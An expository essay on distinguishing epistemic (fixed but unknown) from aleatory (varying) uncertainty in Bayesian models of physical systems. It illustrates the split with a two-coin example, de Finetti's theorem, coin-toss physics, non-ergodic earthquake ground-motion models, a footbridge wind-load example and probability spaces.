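# Separating epistemic from aleatory uncertainty in Bayesian models of physical systems, and what it changes for decisions

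## The two kinds of uncertainty and the basic tools

Probabilistic models of physical systems, such as bridges, pipelines and earthquake faults, involve two kinds of uncertainty. Some quantities are fixed but unknown. A corroded patch in a steel pipe, for example, has a definite depth today, whether or not anyone has measured it. Other quantities vary from one occasion to the next, such as the height of the year's highest wave. Risk analysts call uncertainty about the fixed quantities epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge, and uncertainty about the varying ones aleatory, from the Latin for dice. Bayesian statistics expresses both kinds as probabilities and uses the same arithmetic to update them when data arrive. That arithmetic can combine them into one number, but the number alone doesn't show how much of the uncertainty an inspection or a test would remove.

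Agrell, Dahl and Hafver (2021) illustrate the difference with two coins in *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins*, a paper about simulation models that engineers keep updating with data from one particular system. One coin lands heads with chance 0.5, the other with chance 0.99. Somebody has picked one of them, and a bettor considers the two equally likely to have been picked. For the bettor, the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.745.

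The figure of 0.745 combines uncertainty about which coin is on the table with uncertainty about how it will land. The coin stays the same from toss to toss, but the result can vary even when we know which coin it is. Neither coin has a 0.745 chance of heads. For a single toss at fixed stakes, a bettor who cares only about the odds would treat the mystery coin just like a third coin known to have exactly that chance. Over 1,000 tosses, however, the third coin would give about 745 heads, while the mystery coin would give about 500 or about 990 and practically never anything near 745.

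Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty about something fixed but unknown, which the modeller could reduce by gathering information. Aleatory uncertainty is variation from one occasion to the next that the modeller treats as irreducible within the model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. Both definitions depend on the modeller's judgement, so the classification is partly a choice.

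In an offshore pipeline model that Agrell and colleagues describe, the depth of a defect in the corroded pipe has one fixed value. The uncertainty about it is epistemic, and noisy measurements can narrow it down. Next year's highest wave carries both kinds of uncertainty, as the toss of the mystery coin does. No instrument can measure that wave today, because the weather that will raise it has not happened yet. The engineer's distribution for it also comes from a limited run of past records and may be wrong. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, make the same point about wind loads on a building. The wind is aleatory, but the statistical description of it rests on data and improves as more arrive.

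One way to separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty is to imagine having far more data than anyone will ever get. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) wrote *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). They asked readers to imagine thousands of years of earthquake and ground-motion records from a single site. Those records would remove almost all the epistemic uncertainty, but the strongest shaking in the coming year would still be a matter of chance.

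### Probabilities for the coin and for the toss

The coin example uses a few mathematical tools that larger models also use. A random variable is a quantity with an uncertain value, together with a probability for each value it might take. In the example, the outcome of the toss, $Y$, and the coin's chance of heads, $\theta$ (theta), are both random variables, and $\theta$ is either 0.5 or 0.99. Statisticians call $\theta$ a parameter, which is a fixed, unknown quantity on which the distribution of a varying quantity, here $Y$, depends.

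A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, $P(A \mid B) = P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$. Rearranged for the coin, it gives

$$P(Y, \theta) = P(Y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The factor $P(Y \mid \theta)$ describes how tosses vary once the coin is known, so it represents the aleatory uncertainty. The factor $P(\theta)$ represents the epistemic uncertainty. Multiplying them gives a probability for every combination of coin and outcome.

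| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with chance 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| Coin with chance 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.745 | 0.255 | 1 |

The bottom row is the predictive distribution, meaning the distribution of the next outcome after averaging over everything still unknown about the parameter. When $\theta$ can take a continuous range of values, as a defect depth can, an integral does the job of the column sums:

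$$P(Y) = \int P(Y \mid \theta)\,dP(\theta).$$

Now suppose the coin comes up heads. Only the heads column remains possible, and the probability that this is the 0.99 coin becomes 0.495/0.745, or about 0.66. That division is Bayes' theorem. For any data $D$,

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the prior, the distribution of the parameter before seeing the data, and $P(\theta \mid D)$ is the posterior, the distribution after seeing them. The likelihood, $P(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the data if the parameter had that value. If the coin had come up tails, the posterior probability of the 0.99 coin would have been 0.005/0.255, or about 0.02. One tail therefore nearly settles which coin it is, while one head leaves much more doubt because both coins often land heads.

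Engineers use the theorem in the same way. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), for example, applies it to the rate at which the turbine at a particular power plant trips, or shuts itself down. The prior is based on general knowledge of the design and the record of similar plants. The likelihood is based on how many times the plant's own turbine has tripped in its years of operation.

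The last tool is expectation, the average of a random variable's possible values weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the expectation of $\theta$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.745, the same as the predictive probability of a head. For a repeated event with two outcomes, the predictive probability that an outcome occurs next always equals the current expectation of its unknown chance. After a head, the weights become roughly 0.34 and 0.66, and the predictive chance of another head rises to about 0.83. After a tail, it falls to about 0.51. Either result changes the weights but not the coin or $P(Y \mid \theta)$.

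### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The example so far assumes that a coin has a chance of heads. Many Bayesians would not accept this, because they read every probability as a degree of belief. On that reading, it is hard to see what an unknown chance could be, since a degree of belief is not a feature of the outside world that its holder could be ignorant of. Shahmoradi (2018), in *Multilevel Bayesian Parameter Estimation in the Presence of Model Inadequacy*, concludes that all uncertainty is epistemic.

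A coin flip lends this worry some support. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024) asks someone for the probability of heads before a flip and hears "50–50". He then flips the coin, peeks, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and then repeat the answer, although the outcome is now fixed and they just don't know it. If the same number applies before and after the flip, the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty might seem to make no difference.

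The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, who held that probability does not exist as a feature of the world, solved this problem. His solution starts from the judgement that observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their joint probability. Tosses of the mystery coin are exchangeable. Heads then tails has probability 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.0099, or about 0.13, and so does tails then heads. But the tosses are not independent, because the first gives information about the coin and hence about the second. If they were independent, with a 0.745 chance of heads, each of those sequences would have a probability of about 0.19.

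De Finetti's theorem says that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn its members independently, given an unknown parameter. For two-valued outcomes, the probability of $r$ heads in $n$ tosses must take the form

$$P(r \text{ heads in } n) = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{r}\,\theta^{r}(1-\theta)^{n-r}\,dF(\theta).$$

Everything in front of $dF(\theta)$ is the ordinary binomial formula for independent tosses of a coin with known chance $\theta$. The distribution $F$ weights the possible values of $\theta$. With the two coins, $F$ puts half its weight on 0.5 and half on 0.99, so the integral becomes an average of two terms. Such a mixture is clearly exchangeable. More surprisingly, the converse also holds for infinite sequences. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) states that there is no other way to construct exchangeable variables in that case. De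 Finetti's 1929 proof covered only outcomes with two possible values, such as heads or tails, and later versions extend to measured quantities such as loads and wave heights.

The theorem also gives $\theta$ a meaning that someone who thinks all probability is belief can accept. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the fraction of heads converges with probability one to a limit, and that limit is $\theta$, the unknown "chance". Nobody knows this long-run fraction yet, but people can sensibly hold opinions about it, and $F$ represents those opinions. SSHAC used this argument to answer the charge that its split was inconsistent with Bayesian probability. It treated aleatory uncertainties as frequencies in a set of exchangeable events, and an analyst who does not know the frequencies puts a probability distribution over them. Someone who thinks all probability is belief can therefore write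 down the same $P(Y \mid \theta)$ and $P(\theta)$, and do the same calculations, as someone who thinks coins have real chances. The theorem shows that the reasoning does not need real chances, but, as Daniel Herrmann noted in a comment on the LessWrong essay *chance is in the map not the territory*, it does not rule them out.

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite exchangeable sequence. If an urn holds one red ball and one black ball and we draw both, red-black and black-red each have probability one half. The draws are exchangeable, but two reds cannot occur. No mixture of independent, identically distributed draws can reproduce this, because any such mixture that gives red an even chance on each draw gives two reds a probability of at least one quarter. To apply the theorem to forty pipe joints, an engineer has to regard them as the start of a sequence that could go on indefinitely.

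Exchangeability is also a judgement, and *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that de Finetti meant it as an expression of someone's information, not as a physical property of the sequence. That judgement can be poor. If corrosion thins a pipe's wall a little more every year, the order of its yearly failure records matters, and an engineer who knows about the corrosion should not treat the years as interchangeable.

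De Finetti's theorem also doesn't show where to draw the line between the two uncertainties in a real model. The repeated trials are obvious for a coin, but not for a fault that has ruptured twice in recorded history. SSHAC had already conceded that the theorem offers no recipe for the separation when a panel reviewed its work in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. The panel argued that the theorem shows how to combine the two uncertainties into a total, but not how to separate them in practice or make decisions with them, and concluded that it was not relevant to whether the distinction is necessary. The panel seems right about these limits, but the theorem does at least show that a Bayesian can use the distinction coherently.

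### Where the words come from

The ambiguity is about as old as probability. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) that the modern concept appeared around 1660 with two meanings, which Suárez describes in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling* as degree of belief and objective chance or tendency. Hacking's chapter *Duality* (2006) includes examples of both from those years. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt published inferences from mortality records, which count recurring events. Around the same time the young Leibniz, then a law student, thought of assigning numerical probabilities to legal problems, which concern how far to believe a claim about a single case.

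Three centuries later, Kaplan and Garrick met the same ambiguity in nuclear risk analysis. They concluded that the two opposing schools of probability were both right but used one word for two ideas. They kept "probability" for a state of confidence and used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones. To show the difference, they asked for the probability of heads on a coin's next toss and for the percentage of heads in 10,000 tosses. The first answer is a single number. The second is a curve that gives a probability for each possible percentage, and for the mystery coin it has two narrow spikes. Averaging the curve gives the single number, but the curve can't be reconstructed from that number alone.

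Kaplan and Garrick called this "probability of frequency" and used it to express confidence in a risk curve, which plots how likely damage of each size is. When an analyst presents such a curve, someone in the audience always asks how confident the analyst is in it. The question is hard to make sense of if the curve already expresses the analyst's confidence. But if the curve shows frequencies, the analyst can answer by drawing a family of curves and attaching a level of confidence to each.

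The present vocabulary settled later than the idea. *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, a conference abstract, dates wide use of the two concepts in earthquake work to the 1980s, but the names still varied in the 1990s. The bibliography of *Latin hypercube sampling and the propagation of uncertainty* lists a 1996 guest editorial by Helton, in a reliability journal, with "aleatory and epistemic uncertainty" in its title, followed by a 1997 work by Helton with "stochastic and subjective uncertainty" instead. SSHAC chose "aleatory" and "epistemic" in 1997 because each term had only one meaning, whereas "uncertainty", which other writers had been using for the epistemic part alone, had too many. The committee added that the separate names did not imply two fundamentally different kinds of thing.

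## Deciding which quantities are fixed unknowns and which vary

A modeller has to decide which uncertain inputs belong in $\theta$, with the fixed unknowns, and which belong in $Y$, with the quantities that vary. This looks easy for the mystery coin, but competent engineers can sort the same inputs differently when they model the strength of a bridge or the shaking an earthquake causes at one spot. Three tests can guide the decision: whether anyone could reduce the uncertainty, which observations count as repeats of each other, and whether the quantity keeps its value from one occasion to the next. The tests usually give the same answer, but not for every input.

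### Three tests

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen classify an uncertainty by whether the modeller sees a way to reduce it. They defend this test on practical grounds, because it makes clear which uncertainties could be reduced, and an engineer with an inspection budget needs to know that. The drawback is that the classification depends on the engineer's equipment and imagination. Uncertainty about the same crack inside a steel casting is epistemic for a firm that owns an X-ray machine and aleatory for a firm that can think of no way to find it.

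The seismologists Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, start from the data instead. They ask the modeller to first define an "experimental concept", a rule set outside the model that picks out a collection of past and future observations the modeller judges exchangeable given certain explanatory variables. By de Finetti's theorem, such observations have a well-defined long-run frequency. These frequencies describe the aleatory uncertainty, and uncertainty about their values is epistemic.

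Suppose a modeller records each year whether the shaking at one site passed a threshold. If the years are exchangeable, the fraction of years with strong shaking is a fixed number that is not yet known. If the modeller thinks a large earthquake nearby makes strong shaking more likely in the following year, "large earthquake last year" becomes an explanatory variable. The years then fall into two classes, each with its own frequency of strong shaking.

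This approach partly answers an objection from the National Academies panel that reviewed SSHAC's work. The panel considered a site in the eastern United States, where little is known about the faults. One modeller can assume that earthquakes strike at random across a whole region, at a constant average rate, while another can model individual faults with uncertain positions, sizes and states of stress. The total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both models, but far more of it is epistemic in the second. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is epistemic. An experimental concept doesn't depend on either model, so two modellers who agree on it are at least estimating the same frequencies. They may still disagree about which years are exchangeable, but that disagreement is explicit, and observations can count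 against a model that gets the frequencies wrong.

The simplest test is whether the quantity keeps its value on the next occasion. The depth of the pipeline defect stays the same from one storm to the next, but the height of the waves changes. The modeller has to define an occasion before using this test. For the owner of one bridge, an occasion may be a year of traffic, and the strength of the girders carries over from year to year. For an authority that writes design rules for thousands of bridges, the next occasion is the next bridge, and its strength will be different.

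The tests give different answers for quantities that are fixed but can't be measured. If an anchor is cast so deep in concrete that nobody will ever inspect it, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test, taken literally, makes its strength aleatory. But a model that drew a new strength every year would miss the fact that an anchor that is weak this year will also be weak next year. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainties can make random events depend on each other, and that an analyst who gets the character of the uncertainty wrong may overlook this dependence. Next week's wind is the opposite case, because wind varies from week to week but a forecast can reduce the uncertainty about it.

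It therefore seems best to place a quantity in the model according to whether it persists, and to choose what to measure according to whether the uncertainty about it can be reduced. The anchor then belongs in $\theta$, with a note that no inspection will help. The wind stays among the varying quantities, and the forecast enters as an explanatory variable.

### Whether chance is real

None of these tests requires the modeller to know whether the world contains real randomness, which is disputed. The statistician Dennis Lindley and the physicist E. T. Jaynes held that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge. SSHAC recommended the split but acknowledged that de Finetti and the statistician Morris DeGroot thought the same.

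The National Academies panel gave a reason from seismology for this view. Whether a strong earthquake strikes near a site in the next few decades depends largely on the present physical condition of the crust there. That condition is a fact, even though nobody can observe it well enough. When we have nothing better, a long-run frequency of earthquakes is a reasonable measure of our ignorance, but it gives little information about randomness in the rock.

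Defenders of objective chance often begin with quantum physics. Quantum theory gives a probability that a radioactive atom will decay within the hour, and on the standard interpretation no further fact about the atom would improve the prediction. This doesn't settle the dispute, because some interpretations, such as David Bohm's, are deterministic. Radioactive decay is also very different from the uncertainties that worry bridge engineers, which come from weather, steel and soil.

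Another defence treats chance as relative to a level of description. The description "somebody flips a coin" covers an enormous number of exact hand movements, some of which produce heads and some tails. It doesn't determine the outcome, yet the proportion of heads is stable, and people with quite different opinions can measure it. Lindley's side can reply that the description leaves out the details that determine the outcome, and that leaving them out amounts to not knowing them. The two sides then agree about the physics of the flip and disagree only about whether a probability that depends on a description should be called a chance.

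Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* that structural engineers are still debating what "probability" means after using the term for more than 50 years. Some read a failure probability as the average number of failures in a group of similar structures over a period. Others read it as the decision maker's degree of belief. Many call it "nominal" to stress that the number holds only given a model and the available observations.

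### The physics of a coin toss

Coin tossing is a good test of these positions because the physics is well understood and there is plenty of data. The mathematician Joseph Keller studied an idealised coin with no thickness that spins end over end, meets no air resistance and doesn't bounce. Its upward speed and rate of spin determine the result. Keller proved that such a coin becomes fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin (Physics Today, 2011). The harder the toss, the smaller the change in the thumb's movement needed to turn heads into tails. For a vigorous toss, almost any smooth spread of launch speeds therefore gives close to half heads, so people who disagree about how launch speeds vary can still agree on the chance of heads.

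Real coins behave much the same. According to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), the statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build him a mechanical coin flipper. The coin landed the same way whenever the machine launched it in exactly the same way, so the variation in ordinary tosses comes from human hands.

Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery then worked out what happens when the coin wobbles, in *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* (2007). Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the geometry with arrows. One arrow sticks straight out of the face that is up at the start. Another represents the coin's angular momentum and, for a wheel, would lie along the axle. In free flight the angular momentum arrow stays put. The coin's own arrow keeps a constant angle $\psi$ to it and sweeps around it in a circle.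 If $\varphi$ measures how far around the circle it has gone, the upward component of the coin's arrow is

$$\tau = \cos^2\psi + \sin^2\psi\,\cos\varphi.$$

The starting side is up whenever $\tau$ is positive. In a perfect end-over-end flip, $\psi$ is 90° and the first term is zero, so each side is up half the time. At any other angle the first term is positive, so the starting side is up more than half the time. With $\psi$ at 60°, it is up for about 61% of the cycle.

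Probability comes in only at the catch. After a vigorous flip, tiny differences in launch and timing put the coin at very different points of its cycle, so Diaconis and colleagues treated $\varphi$ as evenly spread. The chance of landing on the starting side is then the fraction of the cycle for which $\tau$ is positive:

$$p(\psi) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\cot^2\psi\right), \qquad 45^\circ < \psi < 135^\circ.$$

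At 80° this gives 0.510. From high-speed film of ordinary flips, they estimated a chance of about 0.51.

Checking such a small bias took a very large experiment. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people, who used coins of 44 types and noted the starting side. The coins landed on that side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, and landed heads 50.0% of the time. The tossers knew what the experiment was testing, so some of them could in principle have steered their coins, but an audit of the video recordings found nothing suspicious. The same-side rate was still 50.6% when the researchers excluded the four people with the highest rates.

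Those figures rest on two different experimental concepts. The frequency of heads is one half if the repeats are "tosses by anybody, from either side", and nearly 51% if they are "tosses that start heads up". The coin and the physics are the same, and only the explanatory variable has changed. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that a bettor who knew the starting side would gain about 19 dollars over 1,000 one-dollar bets.

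The tossers also differed from each other, which the pooled figure of 50.8% doesn't show. Individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, and the researchers estimated a standard deviation between people of about 1.6 percentage points. The standard deviation in the chance of heads between coins was only about 0.2 points. Their fuller model therefore treats each person's same-side chance as a separate fixed unknown, which can be estimated more precisely as that person makes more tosses.

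Even that unknown was not completely fixed, because the bias started at about 51.5% and faded as people kept flipping. The researchers suggest that practice over some 10,000 flips might nearly remove it, though tiredness or wandering attention could also explain the decline. So they fitted another model in which each person's chance drifts from toss to toss. A modeller could safely treat the chance as constant over 100 tosses but not over 10,000.

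Bartoš and colleagues note that the physics supports the claim that nobody can bias a coin, provided it isn't bent and doesn't spin on the ground. So the coin's chance of heads in the running example, $\theta = 0.99$, must describe the coin together with a way of tossing it, for instance by someone who starts it heads up and barely turns it over.

Lindley and someone who believes in chance could write down the same model for these results, as de Finetti's theorem leads one to expect. Both would treat $\varphi$ as varying, because it differs at every toss and nobody will measure it in time. They would include the tosser's bias in $\theta$, because it stays mostly the same from toss to toss and can be learned from a long record. They would disagree only about whether to call the spread in $\varphi$ ignorance or chance.

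Lombardi (2017), in *The epistemic and aleatory uncertainties of the ETAS-type models*, makes much the same argument about earthquakes. Nobody knows what science will eventually be able to predict, so aleatory uncertainty has to be defined relative to a model. It will include some things that could be known, and it can shrink when the modeller adds parameters. Believing that the randomness is inherent in nature does some harm if it persuades people to stop looking for those parameters. Marzocchi and Jordan complain that people who are pessimistic about prediction overlook how well careful testing can separate predictable behaviour from the rest.

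### How a quantity changes category

An unbuilt bridge does not yet have a strength. The designer treats strength as varying because steel and workmanship differ between bridges built to the same drawings. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes the corresponding interpretation of reliability as the proportion of systems that meet the requirement when many go into service, each with its own random loads, dimensions and materials.

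Li and colleagues give an example in which strength and load are normally distributed. Strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The probability that load exceeds strength is then about 0.27%.

Once the bridge is built, its strength is a fixed number that nobody knows. Without new measurements, the engineer has no reason to change the distribution, so the probability of failure under the first load is still 0.27%, just as the odds on Spiegelhalter's covered coin stayed at 50–50 after it landed. But the engineer can now test a sample of the steel or drive heavy lorries across to learn more about the strength. Every later load will also act on a bridge of that same strength, whereas a second bridge would have its own.

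The designer could also have reduced the spread before construction by insisting on stricter quality control at the steelworks, which would have made the bridges themselves more alike. Testing the finished bridge changes only what the engineer knows. Strength can also change after completion as the girders corrode, so a modeller looking 50 years ahead may have to treat that change the way the coin researchers treated practice.

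Quantities also change category when the modeller adds a variable, even though nothing physical has changed. Bommer (2022), in *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*, prefers the phrase "apparent randomness", because analysts always measure scatter relative to a particular model. For example, recorded ground accelerations scatter widely around the predictions of a model that uses only an earthquake's magnitude and distance. The scatter shrinks appreciably if the model also distinguishes rock from soil, but anyone using it then has to find out what lies under the site.

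### The ergodic assumption in earthquake models

Earthquake engineers have taken the distinction between fixed unknowns and varying quantities much further than engineers working on rock and soil. Few places have many recordings of strong shaking, so modellers traditionally pool records from similar geological settings around the world. They fit one formula for the typical shaking and one measure of the scatter around it, and apply both to any site in such a setting. This relies on the ergodic assumption that the scatter between places can stand in for the scatter at one place over a long time.

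Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues (2021), in *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models*, show what is wrong with it. In slightly simplified notation, the traditional model is

$$y_{es} = f(M, R, V) + B_e + W_{es}.$$

Here $y_{es}$ is the logarithm of the shaking from earthquake $e$ at site $s$. The function $f$ gives the typical value for an earthquake of magnitude $M$ at distance $R$, on ground of stiffness $V$. The terms $B_e$ and $W_{es}$ both count as aleatory. $B_e$ is how much harder or more gently than usual this earthquake shook every site, and $W_{es}$ is whatever remains.

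Two sites with the same average stiffness can have quite different layers of soil and rock beneath them. Each site amplifies waves in its own way, and does so again in the next earthquake. Part of $W_{es}$ therefore keeps its value, and the modeller can separate it out:

$$W_{es} = S_s + \varepsilon_{es}.$$

The site term $S_s$ is a fixed unknown, which we can learn from recordings at the site. Only $\varepsilon_{es}$ changes from one earthquake to the next. Fully non-ergodic models also treat the effects of the region where the earthquakes start and the path the waves take through the crust as fixed unknowns.

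Lavrentiadis and colleagues cite a study of Taiwanese records by Lin and others, in which the source, path and site terms together lowered the aleatory standard deviation by about 40%. The path terms contributed most, followed by the site terms. A 40% cut in the standard deviation reduces the variance by 64% (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021) gives a similar range, with the aleatory variance of fully non-ergodic models 60 to 70% below that of ergodic ones. For coin tossers, differences between people account for only about a thousandth of the variance, or roughly 0.0156² out of 0.25 when a toss is scored 1 for "same side" and 0 otherwise.

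Relabelling the scatter adds no information about a site, so Lavrentiadis and colleagues point out that the total uncertainty should stay about the same size under either approach. At a site with no recordings, $S_s$ is unknown, and its spread moves from aleatory to epistemic uncertainty. The total falls only when recordings come in, and these can also shift the prediction up or down. *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (2021) finds that, at an example site in Berkeley, the non-ergodic approach can change the mean level of shaking by a factor of two to four at moderate to long return periods (the average times between recurrences).

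Modellers have too few recordings to estimate every term separately. On a grid of five-kilometre squares, California has about 20,000 points, so one source, one path and one site term for each would make 60,000 unknowns. The datasets hold around 10,000 recordings at most. Modellers therefore assume that neighbouring places have similar terms, so that only about ten quantities control how the terms vary across the map.

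Most of the Californian records also come from earthquakes of magnitude 3 to 5 at distances of 20 to 200 kilometres. The shaking that matters most around San Francisco may come from an earthquake above magnitude 7 on a fault less than ten kilometres away. An engineer who uses a site term there has to assume that it will be the same in a large, nearby earthquake as in many small, distant ones. Soft soil can respond differently to very strong shaking, so the engineer needs to check that the site term persists over the whole range of conditions the model is meant to cover.

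### Sorting the inputs of one system

Lombardi sorted a complete model of earthquakes in central Italy this way. It was an epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger others. Lombardi treated eight parameters and a map of background activity as epistemic, and the history of earthquakes as aleatory. The study compared 1,000 fitted versions of the model with 10,000 simulated histories for each day, and found that the histories varied much more than the fitted versions.

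The method may explain part of that gap. The 1,000 versions come from running one search algorithm repeatedly on the same earthquakes, so their spread may understate how much another decade of data would have changed the parameters. Lombardi also warns that a single model doesn't cover all the epistemic uncertainty, which could grow when new data and rival models arrive.

A smaller example is a finished steel footbridge in a windy valley. Its owner wants to know whether next year's strongest wind will overload it. The inputs can be sorted in four steps.

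1. Say what one occasion is and which observations count as repeats. Here an occasion is one year at this bridge, and the modeller judges the years exchangeable.
2. Ask whether each input will have the same value next year. If so, it goes in $\theta$. If it takes a new value, it goes with the varying quantities.
3. If an input carries over only in part, split it into a part that stays and a part that changes.
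4. Ask what anyone could measure before the owner has to decide. The answer leaves the sorting alone but shows where a measurement could help.

| Input | On the next occasion | Place in the model | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the main girder | Same, apart from slow corrosion | Fixed unknown | Testing a steel sample |
| Error in the formula that turns wind speed into force | Same | Fixed unknown | A wind-tunnel test |
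| Average of the yearly highest wind loads | Same, if the climate is steady | Fixed unknown | More years of records |
| This year's departure from that average | New | Varies | Nothing a year ahead |
| Reading error of a wind gauge | New at each reading | Varies | Averaging many readings |

Next year's highest wind load takes up two rows of the table because it is a mixed quantity. Write it as $L = \mu + D$, where $\mu$ is the long-run average and $D$ is the year's departure from it. Suppose that $D$ has a standard deviation of 4, as in Li and colleagues' example, and that the engineer knows this figure but has learned about $\mu$ only from 16 years of independent records. The uncertainty about $\mu$ then has a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt{16} = 1$, and the variance of next year's load is

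$$\operatorname{Var}(L) = \underbrace{4^2}_{\text{varies}} + \underbrace{1^2}_{\text{fixed unknown}} = 17.$$

Another 48 years of records would reduce this variance only from 17 to 16.25. If the girder's strength has a standard deviation of 10, as in the same example, and the wind formula is accurate, the margin between strength and load has a variance of 100 + 17 = 117. Fixed unknowns account for 101 of that, of which 100 comes from the girder's strength. Before the bridge was built, they would have accounted for only 1, because the girder's strength would still have counted as a quantity that varies.

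## Writing the split into a probability space

After sorting the quantities, the modeller has to express the split mathematically. For the mystery coin, the formula $P(Y, \theta) = P(Y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$ is enough, because the only fixed unknown is a single number, $\theta$. Other models have hundreds of fixed unknowns, and in some the unknown is a whole curve. Measure theory, the foundation of modern probability, lets the modeller specify which statements concern fixed unknowns without first choosing a parameter.

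### Outcomes, events and a measure

A probability space consists of a set of outcomes, a collection of events and a measure. The outcome set $\Omega$ (capital omega) lists every way things could turn out. Each outcome is a complete description, so for one toss of the mystery coin it includes both the coin and the result:

$$\Omega = \{(0.5, H),\ (0.5, T),\ (0.99, H),\ (0.99, T)\}.$$

An event is a set of outcomes. "Heads", for example, is the set containing $(0.5, H)$ and $(0.99, H)$. The four outcomes form $2^4 = 16$ sets, including the empty set, which cannot happen, and $\Omega$, which must. The collection of events, $\mathcal{F}$, can include all 16. When the outcomes cover a continuous range, as defect depths do, some sets are too irregular to have a length, and $\mathcal{F}$ has to leave them out. $\mathcal{F}$ must still be a sigma-algebra, which means it contains $\Omega$, the opposite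 of every event in it, and the union of any sequence of its events.

The measure $P$ gives each event a probability between 0 and 1, and gives $\Omega$ a probability of 1. If events exclude each other, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. For the coin, the earlier table of coins and results lists the probabilities.

Probabilities are assigned to events, which are sets of outcomes, because single outcomes often have probability zero. In *Conceptual Structure of the 1996 Performance Assessment*, Helton, Anderson and colleagues describe the safety analysis of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. An outcome in that analysis is one possible history of the site over the next 10,000 years, including the time and place of every borehole drilled into it. Each history has probability zero, except the one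 in which nothing disturbs the site. A set of histories, such as all those with at least two boreholes, can have a positive probability. Helton and colleagues suggest asking what the outcome set is in any probabilistic calculation, because nobody can properly understand the calculation without knowing it.

A random variable is a function that assigns a value to each outcome. In the coin example, $\theta$ equals 0.5 for the first two outcomes and 0.99 for the other two. A variable is measurable with respect to a collection of events if the collection contains every event about the variable's value, such as "$\theta$ is 0.99" or "the defect is deeper than 3 mm".

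### The epistemic events

Nothing in $P$ shows which probabilities are epistemic. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) notes that epistemic and aleatory probabilities obey the same mathematics, and that only the epistemic kind is controversial. Some analysts avoid epistemic probability by using intervals for the fixed unknowns. They would report only that the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.5 and 0.99. Agrell and colleagues use probability for both kinds of uncertainty and mark the difference with a smaller collection of events inside $\mathcal{F}$, called the epistemic sigma-algebra, $\mathcal{E}$. It contains the events that concern only the fixed unknowns. For the two coins, it has four members.

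| Epistemic event | Outcomes in it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible event | None | 0 |
| The coin has chance 0.5 | $(0.5, H)$, $(0.5, T)$ | 0.5 |
| The coin has chance 0.99 | $(0.99, H)$, $(0.99, T)$ | 0.5 |
| Certain event | All four | 1 |

Someone who saw which coin was picked but not the toss can always say whether each of these four events occurred. Each of the other 12 events in $\mathcal{F}$, including "heads" and "the 0.99 coin landed heads", would leave that person unsure for at least one choice of coin.

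The sigma-algebra rules suit such a collection because its members are assumptions a modeller might make. A modeller who can assume that the coin is the 0.99 one can also assume that it isn't, and one who can make each of two assumptions can also make both together.

Agrell and colleagues call a quantity purely epistemic if it is measurable with respect to $\mathcal{E}$, and purely aleatory if it is independent of $\mathcal{E}$, so that learning an epistemic event would not change its distribution. By these definitions, $\theta$ is purely epistemic. The result of the toss, $Y$, is neither, because "heads" is not an epistemic event and its probability depends on the coin.

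The four-outcome space contains no purely aleatory quantity except constants. An event independent of the coin would need the same probability under both coins, and only the impossible and certain events have that. To isolate the chance element, the modeller has to describe the toss in more detail. Suppose a computer simulates the toss by drawing a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and reporting heads if $U$ is less than $\theta$. The distribution of $U$ is the same for both coins, so $U$ is purely aleatory, and $Y$ is a function of $U$ and $\theta$. The wind load on the footbridge, $L = \mu + D$, is likewise a function of a purely epistemic quantity, the average $\mu$, and a purely aleatory one, the departure $D$ from that average.

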